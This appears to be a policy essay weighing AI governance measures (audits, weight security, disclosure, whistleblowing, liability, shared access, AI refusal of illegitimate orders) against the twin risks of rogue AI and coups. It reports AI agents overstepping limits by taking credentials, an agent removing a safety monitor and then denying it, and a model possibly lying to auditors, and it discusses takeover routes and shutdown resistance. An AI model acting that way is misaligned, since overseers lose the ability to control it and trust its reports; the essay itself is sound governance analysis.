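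Companies will object that auditors could leak their secrets. Forethought suggests letting an internal team see everything and outsiders see less, or having an AI system answer the auditors' questions without revealing confidential data. However, auditors may not be able to trust the AI's answers. In the July investigation at OpenAI, METR's staff could not rule out that the model helping them had lied.

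The worst abuse would be for a captured auditor to certify a model that is secretly loyal to the government. A legislature can make this harder by having different bodies appoint different auditors, including at least one auditor the executive cannot dismiss.

### Securing the weights from insiders

Good security around a model's weights makes it harder for a thief to steal the model and for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Forethought considers insiders the most serious threat, especially senior executives, who can demand permissions that nobody else has. Security against them would work roughly like this:

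- Different teams write the model's rules, turn the rules into training data, and train the model, so no single team can insert a loyalty at every stage.
- More than one person reviews all the code used in development.
- Staff can use versions without safeguards only through a system that records what they do, or only with several people's permission. Better still, the company avoids making such versions.
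- After training, the company computes a digital fingerprint of the weights and stores it in several places. If anyone later alters the weights, the fingerprint no longer matches.

The fingerprint cannot reveal a loyalty that someone inserted before the company computed it. Retraining is also an unsolved problem, because researchers do it routinely and any retraining could strip out the safeguards.

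These precautions should also hinder a rogue AI. If no single set of keys gives access to very much, a chief executive can do less with one, and so can an AI agent that finds one, as OpenAI's agent did in July.

People inside companies mainly object that reviews and permissions slow research down and that detailed records could end up as evidence in a lawsuit. Supporters of open weights object more fundamentally, because they do not want the weights locked away at all.

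Security can also become a pretext. An executive might restrict the best model to five trusted colleagues, supposedly to prevent theft, creating the exclusive access that makes a coup easier. The rules should therefore limit what any one person can do with the model without reducing the number of people who can see what is happening to it.

### Telling outsiders what the models can do

Nobody can object to a dangerous model without knowing it exists. Forethought wants developers to disclose the capabilities, rules and safeguards of their models, including those that only their own staff use, along with the company's own estimate of coup risk. If publishing this information would be dangerous, developers should still share it with a significant number of employees, government officials, expert bodies, and legislators from every major party.

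Transparency also helps against rogue AI, because outsiders can press a company about warning signs that its own staff have explained away. At present, much depends on companies being candid, and one that kept quiet about such signs might never have to explain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

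Companies worry about trade secrets, and governments worry about showing enemies what is possible. Someone who fears rogue AI might add that news of a breakthrough makes rivals hurry. These concerns justify withholding technical details, but they don't justify letting one official be the only outsider who knows about a breakthrough.

Forethought also asks for information about who uses AI, for what, and with how much compute. This is more dangerous than reporting on models, which reveals little about private citizens, because an abuser could learn from usage reports what an opposition party is working on. Forethought considers usage reports most important for the military and for AI research, and a law could require them only in those two areas. Private verification could prove some facts about other uses without exposing anyone's work.

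### Protecting people who speak up

Whistleblower protection is cheap and requires no new hardware. Forethought treats it as a backup for when other kinds of transparency fail, and wants secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation.

How well it works depends on how many people know about the wrongdoing. If 30 engineers know about a plot and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will do so is about 79 per cent:

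1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

If AI does the engineering and only three people know, the chance that someone speaks up falls to 14 per cent. Legal protection that doubled each person's willingness to speak would raise that chance only to 27 per cent. Protection is therefore most valuable now, while people still do much of the work. A company that keeps humans in the important jobs preserves some of that value.

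Intelligence agencies fear leaks even more than other employers do. A malicious employee could also invent a danger to give a friendly minister grounds for a shutdown, so a report should start an investigation but not count as proof. The most dangerous design is a single channel through which all reports reach someone plotting a coup, because the plotter would learn who is likely to resist. Staff should be able to choose whether to report to a regulator, a legislative committee or an independent body.

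Forethought also proposes that AI systems should alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, takes the opposite position and rules out models enforcing law or morality, including by whistleblowing. Instead, OpenAI's automated monitors look for policy violations, and after human review the company may refer an imminent threat of serious harm to the police.

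OpenAI's caution seems right for public products. A government could define a "coup" to include organising a general strike, and every chatbot would then report users who were planning one. The case for automatic alerts is stronger inside an AI company or an army, where a few users have extraordinary power and less claim to privacy in their work.

### Sharing access without spreading weapons

A plotter with far better AI than everyone else has an enormous advantage. Sharing the best systems removes that advantage, but each additional user could be a thief, a terrorist or a careless operator. Forethought therefore recommends different sharing rules for different AI capabilities.

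| Ability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Designing weapons | Few people, under the oversight of several government bodies |
| Hacking | First those who protect critical systems, then a wider group |
| AI research | The developer's employees and its auditors, so that nobody can hide a loyalty the others are unable to find |
| Planning and strategy | Usually the public, or at least all political parties, company boards and auditors |

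The best number of people to give an ability to depends on how much risk each one adds. Suppose the risk of a coup is 5 percentage points with one holder and falls in inverse proportion to the number of holders, while each holder adds 0.2 points of risk from theft or misuse. The total risk is 5.2 points with one holder, 2 with five, and 4.25 with twenty. If each holder adds only 0.01 points, as might be true of strategic advice, the best number is about 22. In both cases, giving the ability to only one person is a bad choice.

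People who fear rogue AI have another reason to hesitate about open weights, since more copies in more places give an AI more chances to escape. Providing access through the developer's servers reduces this problem, because the developer can still cut off access. Supporters of open weights reply that access is not really shared if someone can withdraw it.

Competition between developers is another way to spread access. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. It also treats human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI has an obvious interest in favoring competition over a government monopoly. Competition between three companies would also do little to help a legislature if none of them gave it access.

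Abuse is most likely where somebody decides who counts as trusted. An official could give the best hacking tools to loyal agencies and call those agencies defenders of critical infrastructure. Publishing the list of recipients, and reserving places on it for opposition legislators and independent auditors, would make this favoritism harder to hide.

### Buterin's liability proposal

Liability lets people who suffer harm sue whoever is responsible. Buterin prefers it to most regulation because, unlike a threshold for training costs, it does not depend on today's technology. In *d/acc* he discusses who might have to pay.

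He begins with users, because they decide what the AI does. If they had to pay for the damage, they would want tools that carried out their intentions and would avoid agents that might act on their own. Making users liable also gives companies less reason to keep models closed, check customers' identities or watch what they do.

An obvious objection is that many users have little money and some are anonymous. Buterin answers that the average customer of an AI company can pay, so developers would still want to sell products that do not expose customers to lawsuits. But he accepts that somebody with enough money must have a reason to take care, and would also consider liability for developers and for deployers, the companies that offer AI as a service. Making either pay is difficult when a model is open, but he expects the most powerful models to be closed.

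His more original idea is to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. For example, if OpenAI's agents had gone on to cause one from Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face would have been partly liable. This liability would give every organisation with a computer or a biology laboratory a reason to secure it, but it could also bankrupt a hospital that could not afford to replace its old software.

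Liability is weakest against the largest disasters. A company worth $10 billion that runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage exposes other people to an expected loss of $10 billion. It cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, and an insurer with money at stake would inspect the company's safeguards. Nothing closes the gap completely, because nobody could sue after a successful AI takeover. Lawsuits over smaller accidents could still make developers fix faults before they become dangerous.

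Buterin concedes that liability does not apply to militaries, and it would not restrain a president who controlled the courts. But liability gives an overseer little new power, because private people can bring the cases and judges decide them in public. The more likely abuses are immunity for a favoured company and many lawsuits against its small competitors. To protect small innovators, Buterin warns against imposing liability everywhere.

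### Defences against hacking and disease

*d/acc* describes three ways an AI could take over the world, each with a matching defence. The AI could hack people's computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or distrust one another.

Secure software and clean indoor air, unlike a shutdown switch, are useful even if both fears are wrong. Criminals already attack hospital computers, and people already catch airborne diseases. These defences also work without anyone having to make the right decision in an emergency. But nobody knows how far they can contain a very capable AI, since that depends on the balance between attack and defence. Designers should therefore treat them as a way to reduce losses, not as a substitute for being able to shut the AI down.

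Few people object to the aim, but people disagree about who should pay and who should get the best tools first. Forethought wants several people to monitor those who use AI to repair software, so that no one can hide a flaw for later use. It would also exclude company executives and other staff well placed to give the AI a secret loyalty.

Biological monitoring carries a milder risk. Testing a city's sewage for viruses reveals almost nothing about any one person, though a sensor in every home could reveal who has visitors. Defence against persuasion is by far the easiest to abuse, because a ministry with the power to remove "AI manipulation" from the internet could use it to censor criticism of itself. Buterin's examples avoid giving any ministry that power. One is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to one another's posts.

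### AI that refuses to help seize power

Plotters who replace soldiers with machines remove a protection against abuse, because soldiers can refuse illegitimate orders. An AI that also refused such orders could restore some of that protection. This appeals to people who fear abusive overseers, but it requires building machines that sometimes disobey, which is a concern for people who fear rogue AI.

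Illegitimate orders are also hard to recognise. After a disputed election, two people may each claim to be the lawful president. Forethought notes that much of a plot may consist of legal activities such as lobbying, and that the pattern may be visible only across many conversations. It therefore wants companies to record and review how people use their systems, which creates the surveillance problem again. Reviewing the records afterwards would also come too late to prevent a massacre if obeying one order is enough to start it.

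Three large developers have published rules on these questions. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic tells its Claude models not to undermine legitimate human oversight, and so not to resist shutdown or retraining. It also absolutely forbids them to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if Anthropic asks. If thieves have stolen the model, or Anthropic is engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping but still not deceive anyone, sabotage anything or resist shutdown. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models. The company also has models for specialised uses, and a coup would be more likely to involve a specialised military model.

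OpenAI's 2025 rules forbade its models from pursuing self-preservation, evading shutdown or accumulating computing power and credentials as goals of their own. Any agreed piece of independent work had to have a time limit, after which the model would stop until someone renewed its permission. To address the abuse of power, OpenAI promised not to let anyone use its models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes". It made these promises in the overview, which it wrote mainly for human readers, and not in the direct instructions to the model.

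OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the promises unchanged. A new section tells the model to actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report signs that somebody has compromised the oversight. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character.

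Microsoft AI released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide the development of the company's models from 2027. Under the code, models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Putting human control first clearly addresses the fear of rogue AI, but it addresses the fear of abusive overseers only if the model can also tell which humans are entitled to control it.

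### Accepting shutdown while refusing orders

To guard against misalignment, developers want a model to accept correction even when it is sure the correction is wrong, because a misaligned model would be sure of that too. To guard against a coup, they want it to refuse to help even when the order comes from the people normally in charge. These demands are in tension because refusing such an order requires the model to rely on its own judgement, which it must distrust when it is being corrected.

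OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that the company aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. It wants them to follow a chain of command, partly because it does not want to decide for everyone what is good for society. This limits the harm a misguided model could do, but it leaves a great deal of power with OpenAI, which can rewrite the most basic rules that users and developers cannot override.

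The best way to reduce the tension is to let a model use its own judgement only to do less, since it cannot take over the world by refusing to act. An AI could obey a request to stop from almost anyone with access to the switch, but refuse to carry out a clearly illegitimate order. Anthropic's constitution follows this approach, and so did OpenAI in 2025, when it told models to do nothing if two of its most basic rules conflicted.

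Plotters can get around this solution by retraining a model that refuses or replacing it with one that complies, and a model that accepts correction will let them. Refusal then only delays the plot, so it is much more useful if good security prevents a few insiders from retraining the model unnoticed.

Machines that refuse all orders during a coup can also help the plotters. In Davidson's scenario, a tenth of an automated force carries out the coup, and the plotters need the rest only to stand aside. Some people would therefore want loyal machines to defend the constitution by force. But an AI that decides for itself when to fight its commanders is very close to the kind of AI that others want to be able to shut down. A safer answer is to keep enough human soldiers, under separate commanders, to stop a small automated force.

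None of this helps unless models follow the rules. The 2025 Model Spec already barred OpenAI's models from gathering credentials for their own purposes, but the company's agents, running with weakened safeguards, did so in July 2026. Constantin reports that the company also admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version. Published rules are still worth having, because auditors can test a model against them and the public can see when a company changes them.

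### Sorting the measures

This ranking rests on judgement, since nobody has quantified how much most of these measures would reduce either risk. The measures nearest the top give an overseer the least new power relative to the protection they provide. Those in the last group could still be right for a designer who is confident about which danger is larger.

| Group | Measure | Condition, or the bet it makes |
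|---|---|---|
| Both camps can accept | 1. Secure software, clean air and vaccines | Several people watch those who search for flaws |
| | 2. Security of weights, including against executives | Secrecy does not shut out auditors |
| | 3. Whistleblower protection for staff | There is more than one place to report |
| | 4. Independent audits for hidden goals | Different bodies appoint the auditors, and a failed audit leads to a second one |
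| | 5. Liability | Large developers carry insurance |
| Acceptable only with safeguards | 6. Reports on what models can do | Several parties receive them, and they leave out ordinary users |
| | 7. AI that refuses illegitimate orders | It never resists being stopped, and insiders cannot secretly retrain it |
| | 8. Shared access to advanced systems | Access depends on the ability, and the list of recipients is public |
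| | 9. A constrained off switch | It passes drills against both a skilled AI and a hostile overseer |
| Bets on one fear | 10. Publishing the weights of the most capable models at once | Bets that overseers are the greater danger and that society can contain a rogue AI |
| | 11. A remote off switch under one official | Bets that rogue AI is the greater danger and that the official's successors will be honest |
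| | 12. Reading what everybody asks an AI | Makes the same bet as the remote switch, and exposes far more people |
| | 13. AI that uses force against leaders it judges illegitimate | Bets that overseers are the greater danger and that the AI's own judgement is sound |
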